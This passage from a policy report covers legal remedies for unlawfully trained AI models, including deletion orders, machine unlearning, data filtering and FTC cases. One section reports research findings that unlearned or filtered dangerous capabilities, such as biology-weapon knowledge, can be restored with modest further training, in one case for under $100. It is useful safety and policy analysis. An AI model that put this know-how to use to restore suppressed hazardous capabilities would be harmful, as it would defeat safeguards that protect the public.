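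Customers can leave on their own, though. Willison tried Kimi with a tool that works with any service accepting requests in OpenAI's format. A business that has built its software around that format can switch suppliers with little more than a new address and password, although some customers will stay longer because of long contracts or habit. A newcomer can also win customers quickly. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

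Staff know-how is harder to take away. While training its latest models, DeepSeek found two techniques that controlled repeated instability, although it does not fully understand why they work. Companies learn such techniques through very expensive experiments, and their engineers would still know them even if a court had every model involved deleted. That knowledge may be useful for years, but it doesn't stay exclusive for as long. Engineers change jobs, and DeepSeek published both techniques.

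The record so far doesn't show that a lead in the AI race always grows or always disappears. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from an American think tank, charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. These figures compare countries, so they could hide a single company whose lead kept growing.

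Part of the catching up may come from distillation. According to SCSP, Anthropic alleges that four Chinese companies used roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. One of them, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. These are claims by competitors, and SCSP cautions that a narrowing gap does not show what caused it.

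If the allegations are right, a developer can lose its advantage while the abilities behind it spread. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes borrowing in the other direction too, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. An ability that began with one company's violation could therefore pass through a foreign rival's model into the products of a third company that had no part in the violation. A deletion order against the first company would not apply to the other two.

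### Published and stolen weights

Publishing a model's weights makes the spread of its abilities much harder to reverse, because anyone who downloads the weights can run or modify the model without the developer's help.

In 2024, Microsoft published the weights of a model called WizardLM 2 under an open licence, then quickly deleted them because nobody had tested the model for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights and shared them again, so Microsoft could not take them back. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) explains that Microsoft could not withdraw the licence either, because the usual open licences are irrevocable.

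Gagnon and colleagues propose licences that a developer could revoke in good faith if a serious problem emerged. In one of their examples, users would have 30 days to stop using the model. Revocation would give the developer a legal claim against companies that ignored the notice, but it would not erase any files, and Gagnon and colleagues doubt that licence terms alone would get the notice to every downstream user. Revocation also wouldn't affect anyone who stole the weights, since they never had a licence. A court can order companies within its jurisdiction to delete their copies, but it can't find every copy or enforce its order in every country.

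A developer that publishes its weights gives up part of the gain, because rivals can use the same model. Publishing can also make the harm to everyone else permanent. If the violation was releasing a model that can help with biological weapons, a penalty could take away everything the developer earned from it, but the capability would still be available.

### Which parts last

The weights in the developer's own storage are less permanent than they look. The file lasts, but a court can order its deletion, and most of its market value may be gone before the court can act. Synthetic data and a head start lose value in much the same way, unless the developer first uses them to gain newer models, know-how or money, which last longer. A court can pursue the newer models if someone can trace them, and the money to the extent that it is net profit. It can't remove the know-how or recall published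 or stolen weights.

This fading mostly weakens deterrence. Suppose the $2 billion gain in the earlier example consists entirely of weights whose remaining value halves every six months, as the developer uses them to earn money and build their successors. A deletion order would still remove $1 billion six months after release. After four years it would remove only about $8 million, and the fine needed to deter the violation would still be about $11.7 billion. To take back much of the gain, a court would have to act within months or trace the gain into later models and profits.

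## Can the gain be removed without destroying the model?

Deleting the weights also destroys whatever the developer built lawfully. If a publisher's archive made up 1% of the training data, a court might prefer to remove that archive's influence and leave the rest of the model working. Achille, Kearns and colleagues, who work for Amazon's cloud business, describe several ways to attempt this in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023). They use "disgorgement" for methods that mostly let the model survive, whereas lawyers often use it for destroying the model.

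People who want data removed from a model can have three goals. They may want the model to stop outputting the publisher's articles, the weights to retain nothing from the archive, or the developer to stop benefiting from having used the articles.

A filter that blocks matching text can stop the output without changing the weights. Removing the data from the weights is much harder. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines successful removal strictly, as producing each possible model with the same probability as training without the data would have.

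Even then, the model may output something close to the removed text. Achille and colleagues point out that a sentence can be the likely answer to a question whether or not the model ever saw it. More worryingly, a model can stop outputting information that its weights still hold. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model may pass the standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering supposedly forgotten information from the scores a model gives to possible next words, with no further training.

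Even if the developer removed the gain from the weights completely, it would keep the money it has earned, its head start and any descendant models. It would also still be liable for the original violation.

### Retraining and separate compartments

The surest method is to retrain the model from random weights without the unlawful data. This automatically meets the strict definition, but retraining a leading model takes weeks or months of computing and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. Achille and colleagues do not consider retraining for every request viable. They add that a retrained model can behave differently enough to disrupt products built on the old one.

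The expense of removing the gain helps deter developers because it works like a fine. But a developer will pay it only if the old model is still worth having. Four years after release, most developers would give up the model instead.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper form of retraining called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". It has to be in place from the start:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate shards, with each item in only one of them.
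2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. It feeds in each shard's data in slices, and saves the model's weights before adding each new slice.
4. It combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote.

To remove an item, the developer goes back to the weights saved just before the slice that contained it and retrains that one model from there. The developer does not retrain the other models because they were not trained on the item.

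Bourtoule and colleagues tested this with 20 shards of 50 slices each. SISA handled eight removal requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on a set of house-number photos 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image recognition task, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a pretrained network reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but SISA cannot remove anything the network learned in pretraining.

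With more shards, each removal requires less retraining, but *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the developer also has more models to train and store. Each model learns from less data, which makes it weaker. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that exact methods of this kind generally fail at modern scale, and that sharding is impractical once a model is finished. If the unlawful documents are in every shard, the developer has to retrain everything.

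Newer designs put the compartments inside a single model. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on public text, then trained separate modules on collections such as news, mathematics and code. They kept the public part fixed so that every module learned to work with it. The finished model has 37 billion weights. Dropping a module removes its dataset's influence without retraining.

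The separation reduces performance somewhat. A version with four modules averaged 47.8 on 24 tests. An otherwise similar model trained on all the data together averaged 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with about twice as much. A gap of almost four points could be a serious commercial disadvantage for a leading developer. The guarantee also doesn't cover the public part, so if the violation were there, the developer would have to start again.

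In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) made the compartments much smaller. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of the roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Every article used a shared set of neurons, the small units that make up a network, plus its own random selection from a reserve pool. The model tended to store facts found in only one article in that article's reserve neurons, and facts repeated in several articles in the shared ones.

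Switching off an article's reserve neurons removed the facts unique to it and kept those it shared with other articles. The resulting model closely matched one trained without the article, and the design did not lower scores on four general tests. A court would have no reason to count the surviving facts as a failure, because the developer would have gotten them from the other articles anyway. However, Ghosal and colleagues have not tested much larger models, and the method can remove only sources that the developer marked before training.

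Compartments could also weaken deterrence. Dropping one removes only what the unlawful data contributed, while deleting a whole model imposes an extra loss that works like a fine. A developer could put legally doubtful data in a separate compartment, use it for as long as possible and drop it if a court objects.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one piece of data. During training, the developer caps how far each example can move the weights, then adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. Achille and colleagues call this in many ways the "gold standard" because it comes with a mathematical proof.

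The proof concerns someone who tries to work out whether the developer trained on a particular item. Suppose their test wrongly answers yes with probability α. The probability that it correctly answers yes is then at most

e^ε × α + δ

where the developer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with 1 billion weights, with ε at 2 and a negligible δ. A test that gives false alarms 1% of the time can therefore detect at most about 7.4% of the items that Google really used.

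An "item" here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Each sequence is a few pages of text, so a novel fills more than a hundred. Under the standard rule for groups, ε adds up across sequences. For three sequences, ε is 6 and the formula gives a limit above 100%, which is no protection against this test. The formula describes the worst case, and the real influence may be far smaller. Google tested about a million samples of the training data and detected no memorisation.

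The loss in quality is large. VaultGemma scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, against 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size. Google says it is roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. A leading developer could hardly accept such a setback when open-weight models are only months behind.

Differential privacy also does not remove most of the collective benefit. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that a model could not learn at all unless every example contributed something. A developer could copy a million articles and train a model that learns almost nothing traceable from each but a great deal from all of them together.

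Achille and colleagues describe another option, dataset emulation, which deliberately keeps the benefit of the original data. The developer trains a model on that data, uses the model to generate a synthetic dataset that resembles the original only in general ways, and trains the final model on the synthetic data. In their example, a flower recognition model trained on synthetic pictures was 52% accurate, compared with 96% for one trained on the originals. If the method improved, a developer could keep protected works out of the final model and still profit from them.

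### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning needs the least computing of the options for a model that already exists, a tiny fraction of what the original training used. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model performs badly on the unwanted material, while trying to preserve everything else. This does not guarantee that the material is gone.

Recent tests suggest that unlearning often fails to remove what a model has learned. Ghosal and colleagues applied a common unlearning method to a model that had learned the Harry Potter books. Further training on part of the books undid the unlearning within ten steps, even for passages outside that part. Their own model keeps the books in a compartment that can be switched off. With it off, the model relearned the text only about as fast as one that had never seen it. In an experiment with Wikipedia articles, ordinary unlearning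 also damaged related facts from other articles at about the same rate as it removed the target.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They tried to remove its knowledge of biology with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic, but 13 million tokens of further training restored it. They also trained a version that confined biology to a small set of weights, which they then erased. Restoring the knowledge in that version took 92 million tokens, although confining it had made training about 6% less efficient.

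The knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. This would be a problem for a court, because developers routinely train their models further for legitimate reasons, and one whose model regained the knowledge could plausibly blame an ordinary update.

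Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude that tests of a model cannot yet show that removal holds across later updates and the outside systems connected to it. The reported results also depend on which tests the researchers chose for trying to recover what was removed. A court that accepted a certificate of unlearning would need to know which of these tests the certifier had run, and to have them repeated after each update.

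### Filtering out dangerous knowledge beforehand

A developer can also try to prevent the model from learning a dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues compared the two approaches in models with 6.9 billion weights. They searched the training documents for suspicious terms, and their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. A more selective filter also used a small AI classifier to check some of the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

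The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards could resist. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried a finer filter that removes individual words and phrases. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed only one-thirteenth as much text to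 regain its medical ability as the finely filtered model did.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by repeatedly suppressing medical knowledge during training, in addition to filtering documents. This table gives the amount of medical text that their models, with about 1 billion weights, needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Safeguard | Tokens needed to recover |
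|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Recovery was about 20 times as hard after suppression as after document filtering alone. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text.

Undoing a data filter also costs little money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Further training restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing in the most expensive case. They estimate that undoing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100 for someone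 who already has suitable data and the skill to use it.

Those conditions may stop an amateur, but they will not stop the developer, which has the skill to restore the capability and may have the data or an old copy of the unfiltered model. An order to remove a capability is therefore close to an order not to use it, and works only if someone checks that the developer complies. Restoring the capability would at least be a new violation, which a court could punish separately.

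Filtering is also hard to get right. Shilov and colleagues note that a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two larger uncertainties: whether bigger models need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. If such abilities can emerge that way, a developer could filter carefully and still get a model with a forbidden capability.

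Once a model is trained, a court can order filtering only by ordering the developer to retrain. The threat of such an order could strongly deter a developer from skipping a required filter to save money, because the filter would have added less than 1% to the computing bill, while retraining means paying the whole bill again. Even if the developer counts each dollar of penalty as only 17 cents, as in the earlier example, the cost of retraining far exceeds the savings. The threat works only while the model is worth retraining, and it may not deter a developer that wanted the capability itself.

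### Measuring what the data contributed

If a court cannot remove the gain, it might still charge the developer for it. To do so, it must estimate how much the unlawful data added to the model's value. The obvious test is to compare the model with one trained without the data, which requires another full training run.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members, offers another approach. Imagine adding the datasets one at a time, in every possible order, and training a new model after each addition. A dataset's Shapley value is the average increase in the model's value when that dataset is added:

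Shapley value of D = average over all orders of [V(earlier datasets and D) − V(earlier datasets)]

Suppose a developer trains a model on two similar news archives, one licensed and one copied without permission. The model is worth $100 million with either archive alone, $110 million with both and nothing with neither. The copied archive adds $100 million if it is included first and $10 million if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, $55 million. But the developer could lawfully have used the licensed archive alone, so it gained $10 million from the violation. A penalty based on the Shapley value would also charge the developer for value it could have had lawfully.

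If the developer had copied both archives, testing them separately would instead understate the gain. Removing either one costs $10 million, which suggests a total gain of $20 million, but removing both costs $110 million. The two Shapley values add up to the correct total. A court could also find that total by removing all the unlawful data together, but this is difficult if each publisher sues separately.

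Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for a leading model. Twenty datasets can be combined in more than a million ways, and each combination requires its own training run. Researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of combinations or from smaller models, and a small model may benefit from different data than a large one.

Influence functions avoid retraining by using calculus to estimate, from the finished weights, how the model would change if one training example had counted slightly less. The estimate is good when the model's error is shaped like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. The error of a large neural network has a far more complicated shape, and Achille and colleagues say the method fails there. Estimating an example's effect is also difficult because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so the effect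 spreads through everything the model learns afterwards.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that tracing risky abilities to particular training examples could help developers choose safer data. A rough estimate may be enough for that because developers can test the result, but a court setting a fine in the billions needs an estimate that can withstand cross-examination.

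Compartments make measurement easier because the developer can switch a dataset off and see what changes. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, their model became worse at writing news but performed about as well on unrelated tasks. Ghosal and colleagues suggest doing the same with individual sources, but have not shown that the results would be reliable.

Even a perfect measurement of performance would not give the dollar value of the gain. In the four-module version of FlexOlmo, adding mathematics, code and educational text raised the mathematics score from 8.1 to 50.7, but raised the score on a group of general multiple-choice tests only from 68.4 to 71.0. That improvement could be worth a lot or very little, depending on what customers use the model for.

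Errors in estimating the gain matter more when the fine has to make up for delay and the chance of escape. In the earlier example, a $2 billion gain required a fine of $11.7 billion. If the court estimated the gain at $1.5 billion, the fine with the same adjustment would be only $8.7 billion, and the violation would still be worth $500 million on average. An overestimate of the same size would add $2.9 billion to the fine, which could discourage training that was probably lawful.

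A developer usually knows its own data better than a court does. If it can tell which material the court's method undervalues, it can copy that material. The court's errors would roughly cancel out for a risk-neutral developer if they were equally likely in both directions and nobody could predict them.

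## What happened when the FTC ordered models deleted?

Between 2019 and 2024, the FTC ordered about ten companies to destroy whatever they had built with unlawfully obtained or misused data, including any models. It did not try to separate the unlawful part of a model from the rest. These orders are the main evidence of how model deletion works in practice.

### The first three orders

Cambridge Analytica profiled voters for political campaigns. In 2014 it paid for a Facebook app that gave people a personality survey and asked for access to their profiles. Commissioner Phillips recounts in *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's 2019 ruling, that half of the participants refused access at first. The app then promised not to download their names or any other identifiable information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs, which identify them. At least 250,000 people agreed, and the app also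 took the profiles of 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends.

Aleksandr Kogan, the researcher who ran the app, trained an algorithm on the survey answers and the Facebook pages that participants had "liked". It learned to predict personality from the likes alone, so Kogan could also score participants' friends, who had never taken the survey.

The FTC's *Final Order* gave Cambridge Analytica ten days from the date it took effect to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that originated from it "in whole or in part". The order imposed no fine, but it required the company to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement and barred it from ever benefiting from the data again.

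Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy 18 months earlier and never answered the FTC's complaint, so the FTC won by default. The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in 'deceptive practices' with Facebook data mining* called the ruling's practical impact unclear because the company had already closed. The FTC also settled with Kogan and the company's former chief executive, who both had to delete the data and any work derived from it.

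An earlier attempt at deletion had failed. Facebook demanded deletion after news reports in December 2015, and Kogan and an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica certified that they had complied. According to Phillips, other people or companies still had the data, or models based on it. Copies therefore remained even if the certifications were true.

Everalbum, a photo storage company, was still in business when the FTC acted. The FTC alleged that the company had combined millions of faces from customers' photos with faces from public datasets, and used the result to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using its customers' biometric information. The order therefore covered models even if they were also trained on lawful public data. Everalbum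 paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Harvard's JOLT Digest reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the order against Everalbum an "important course correction" because Google and Facebook had paid fines in 2019 and kept their algorithms. But the order may have had little effect on Everalbum. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* notes that the photo app had closed in August 2020, while the company continued as Paravision. When the settlement became public in January 2021, Paravision told reporters that its latest model, released in September 2020, used no data from the app's customers.

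If so, the order destroyed models that Paravision had already replaced. The investigation may have prompted the replacement, in which case the threat of deletion had some effect before the order was issued. Either way, the company kept its engineers, its business customers and whatever it had learned from building the old models.

In March 2022 the FTC combined deletion with a fine for the first time. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their personal information without parental permission. According to the FTC, the settlement required the companies to delete the information, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the order, which again covered models developed "in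 whole or in part" from the unlawfully collected data. The FTC could seek a fine because the case involved the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which provides for civil penalties.

### Later orders and their exceptions

In May 2023 the FTC settled with Edmodo, an education technology company that had collected data on students as young as kindergartners. CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool* reports that the company had to delete any models or algorithms it had developed using the data. The settlement also imposed a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because Edmodo could not pay.

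The same month, the FTC announced a settlement with Ring, Amazon's home security camera company. Ring's staff and contractors had reviewed and labelled customers' videos for research. The FTC said Ring would pay $5.8 million for refunds and delete the older videos and any work products derived from them.

The *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023) contains two limits that the earlier orders lacked. It covers only models that Ring has identified, or could reasonably identify, as products of labelled recordings from before March 2018. It also lets Ring keep a model if deletion is "technically infeasible", but Ring's chief executive must name the model in a sworn statement and explain why Ring cannot delete it.

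Deleting a file is easy, so the exception probably matters most when a model is built into other products. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, told CyberScoop that developers do not design AI systems to be rolled back to an earlier point. But a company whose unlawful data has spread through many products may also have gained the most from it, so the exception could protect the largest gains.

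The other limit could reward poor records, because under Ring's order a company that can't trace its data may get to keep models it should have deleted. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had expected deletion orders to encourage careful record-keeping, since a company with poor records would have to delete more than necessary. The word "reasonably" gives the FTC some room to object, but the agency would first have to find the models the company kept.

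The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid extended deletion to harm from the use of AI. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system flagged innocent customers. The order, entered in early 2024, banned the company from using such systems for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the photos it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them. This is the closest the FTC came to ordering deletion for unlawful conduct, although the order still identified the models to delete by the data used to develop them.

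Avast, an antivirus company, promised to protect customers from online tracking and then sold their browsing histories. In 2024, four years after closing its subsidiary Jumpshot, Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to delete the histories and the algorithms that Jumpshot had derived from them.

The FTC also ordered several location-data brokers to delete products built from people's movements. X-Mode and InMarket could keep their products if they got consumers' consent or removed the link to identifiable people. These exceptions protect privacy, but they let a broker keep much of the commercial value of data it had obtained unlawfully.

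### Why Amazon kept Alexa's models

Fortune's *Amazon's Ring and Alexa privacy charges include lessons* (2023) called Amazon the highest-profile target yet of an FTC order to destroy algorithms. That description fits Ring, but the FTC treated Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, very differently.

The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely to improve its speech recognition and failed to honour some requests to delete recordings and location data. According to the FTC, Amazon had to pay $25 million and stop using data covered by deletion requests to create or improve any "data product". The FTC's *Stipulated Order* defines that term to include any service that such data improves.

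The broad definition limited only Amazon's future use of the data. The terms the FTC announced did not require Amazon to delete speech models it had already trained, so the company kept the benefit it had obtained from the recordings, although it could not obtain more from the same data. VentureBeat's *FTC fines Amazon $25M for violating children's privacy with Alexa* quotes an Amazon spokesperson who called the required change to the company's practices "a small modification".

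The FTC's commissioners nevertheless presented the case as a warning to developers of large language models. Bedoya wrote for three of them that machine learning was "no excuse to break the law". Developers could reasonably read the remedy as a milder warning. If Amazon had faced the Everalbum wording, it might have had to rebuild a speech system that millions of households used. The narrower order avoided that disruption but also removed most of the threat that deletion would otherwise pose to a large company.

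### What gives the FTC the power to order deletion?

Deletion matters more to the FTC because the agency often cannot get money. For decades it recovered money for consumers mainly through section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for a permanent injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the section does not authorise monetary relief. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) accepts that the Court was right and asks Congress to change the law.

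The FTC can still obtain money in other ways. It can seek civil penalties under some statutes, such as COPPA, or from a company that breaks an earlier FTC order. Under section 19 of the FTC Act, it can also ask a court for refunds after winning an administrative case, if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Ring agreed to pay without the FTC having to go through this longer process.

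However, the FTC usually cannot fine a company the first time it deceives adults. F in the deterrence condition is then zero unless deletion also destroys something the company built lawfully. An order that removed only the gain would deter no better than disgorgement.

The FTC began ordering deletion before *AMG Capital*, under its general power to make companies stop unlawful practices. In the Cambridge Analytica opinion, Phillips cited Supreme Court decisions that let the agency write its orders broadly enough to prevent similar violations. He described the deletion requirement but did not argue separately for destroying algorithms. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, whom Wilf-Townsend quotes, later gave a different reason: companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data "or any algorithm developed using it".

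The two reasons support different remedies. *AMG Capital* treated an injunction as a way to prevent future wrongs, while taking away a profit corrects a past one. The FTC can therefore defend deletion more safely as a way to stop continuing misuse. That argument is fairly strong for a face recognition model built from the faces of people who never agreed to it. It is weaker for a language model if a few unlawful documents in its training data don't noticeably affect what it writes. Deterrence depends on Slaughter's reason, because any profit a developer expects to keep will tempt it, even if using the model causes no further harm.

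When Wilf-Townsend published his survey in 2025, no court had ruled on whether the FTC could order a company to delete a model. Cambridge Analytica never defended itself, and Everalbum and Ring gave up their right to challenge their orders. A federal judge signed the Ring order, but only after both sides had agreed to it. These companies had little reason to spend millions of dollars defending old models, but a developer whose model was worth billions would have a strong reason to challenge a deletion order.

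### OkCupid and Clarifai

The FTC's OkCupid case shows how a gain can end up with a company that the order doesn't cover. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, founder of the AI company Clarifai, was looking for data. He wrote to one of the founders of the dating site OkCupid that the site must have a "HUGE amount of awesome data", according to court documents quoted in The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai.

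OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location and demographic data. The two companies signed no contract, and OkCupid put no limits on how Clarifai could use the material. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information only with service providers, business partners and related companies, unless it first gave users a chance to opt out. Clarifai did not fit any of these categories, and OkCupid did not tell its users about the sharing. Clarifai trained face recognition models on the photos.

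The FTC opened an inquiry after the *New York Times* reported on the transfer in 2019. The FTC alleges that OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas had concealed the sharing since September 2014 and tried to obstruct the investigation. When the news broke, OkCupid told the media and its users that it was not involved with Clarifai. The FTC had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information.

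The settlement came on March 30, 2026, almost 12 years after the transfer. It prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal information. It includes no fine, because the FTC had no power to impose one for this kind of violation. The Next Web reports that, according to lawyers at Venable, the settlement also lacks the continuing compliance programme that many earlier privacy settlements required. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing or order it to do anything.

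Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with anyone else. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less. Clarifai's own statements are the only public evidence of the deletion. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and The Next Web notes that models derived from them may still exist elsewhere.

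OkCupid was liable because it broke a promise to its users. Clarifai had asked for the photos and had the most direct use for them, but it had made those users no promise. A developer could exploit this gap by getting data from partners who break their own privacy policies. The FTC also has power over unfair practices, which it might have been able to use against Clarifai, but it didn't.

The delay would have weakened even a large fine. At the 15% discount rate used earlier, a dollar payable in 2026 was worth only about 19 cents to a company making its decision in 2014. A fine would have needed to be more than five times the gain to deter the transfer, even if the companies had been certain of getting caught.

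### The FTC's current position

On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deleting data and algorithms is viewed as one of "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the FTC might stop using the remedy for unfair or deceptive privacy practices. Meador's remark is not formal policy, but only two commissioners voted on the settlement, so one commissioner's opinion matters a lot.

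The FTC has also begun to reconsider old orders. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside a 2024 order that had banned Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, from selling a service that generated reviews. The order had not required Rytr to delete a model, but developers can now hope that the FTC will set aside an order against them soon after a change of government.

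A developer cannot count on that, though. The FTC never relied on a special statute to order model deletion, so a later commission could order it again without waiting for Congress. An investigation into a violation committed in 2026 might easily last until the 2030s, when other commissioners will be in charge. The chance of a deletion order is therefore hard to estimate, and probably lower than it seemed in 2023.

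### Regulators outside the FTC

Wilf-Townsend writes that other American public enforcers and private litigants have also begun to seek model deletion. Private litigants may have more reason than the FTC to ask for it in weak cases, because the threat of losing a valuable model could push a developer into a generous settlement.

In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission dealt with a transfer much like OkCupid's. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment company, had sent data on about 40 million users to the Chinese payment company Alipay without proper consent. Alipay used it to build a model that scored the risk that a customer would not have enough money to pay. The commission fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won (roughly $4 million) and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. The FTC's settlement with OkCupid included neither a penalty for the company that shared the data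 nor an order to destroy a model built from it.

In the European Union, national data protection authorities can order companies to erase personal data they processed unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates these authorities, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that they may order the erasure of a training dataset or of the AI model itself, if milder measures are not enough and erasure is proportionate. European regulators therefore have a clearer published basis for deletion than the FTC has, though an opinion is much less of a threat than an actual order.

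European regulators have had trouble enforcing even orders to delete data against foreign companies. France's data protection authority ordered the American company Clearview AI, which had collected billions of images of faces from the internet, to stop processing the data of people in France and delete what it held. Clearview did not comply, and the authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million in 2023. Clearview argued that European law did not apply to it. A regulator would have the same difficulty enforcing an order to delete a model if the developer kept the weights and its assets in another country.

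In 2024, Ireland's data protection authority went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on the social network X to train a leading general-purpose model, Grok, made by X's sister company xAI. X agreed to stop using a set of posts collected over about three months. Grok stayed in service, and the agreement limited later training, much as the Alexa order had.

### Small businesses and old products

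Most of the FTC's deletion orders came when the company or the product had already lost much of its value. This table leaves out the location-data brokers:

| Company | Year of order | Payment | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | None | Bankrupt and closed |
| Everalbum | 2021 | None | Photo app closed, face recognition business continuing |
| WW/Kurbo | 2022 | $1.5 million | Operating |
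| Edmodo | 2023 | $6 million, suspended | No longer operating in the United States |
| Ring | 2023 | $5.8 million | Operating, but the order covered recordings from before March 2018 |
| Rite Aid | 2024 | None | In bankruptcy, and had stopped using face recognition in 2020 |
| Avast | 2024 | $16.5 million | Data subsidiary closed since 2020 |

Ring belonged to one of the world's largest companies, but the FTC's order against it applied to models based on videos that were more than five years old. If a model's remaining value halves every six months, as in the earlier example, less than a thousandth is left after five years. Ring's models may have lost value more slowly than today's language models do. Still, the order is unlikely to have threatened Ring's business.

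The orders may have deterred other companies. A firm that read about Everalbum might have decided to ask its customers' permission before training on their photos, and nobody outside the firm would know. In 2023 an FTC official told CyberScoop that model deletion was a "significant part" of the agency's enforcement strategy for AI, so a lawyer advising a developer that year had good reason to take the threat seriously. After the OkCupid settlement, the same lawyer would probably advise less caution.

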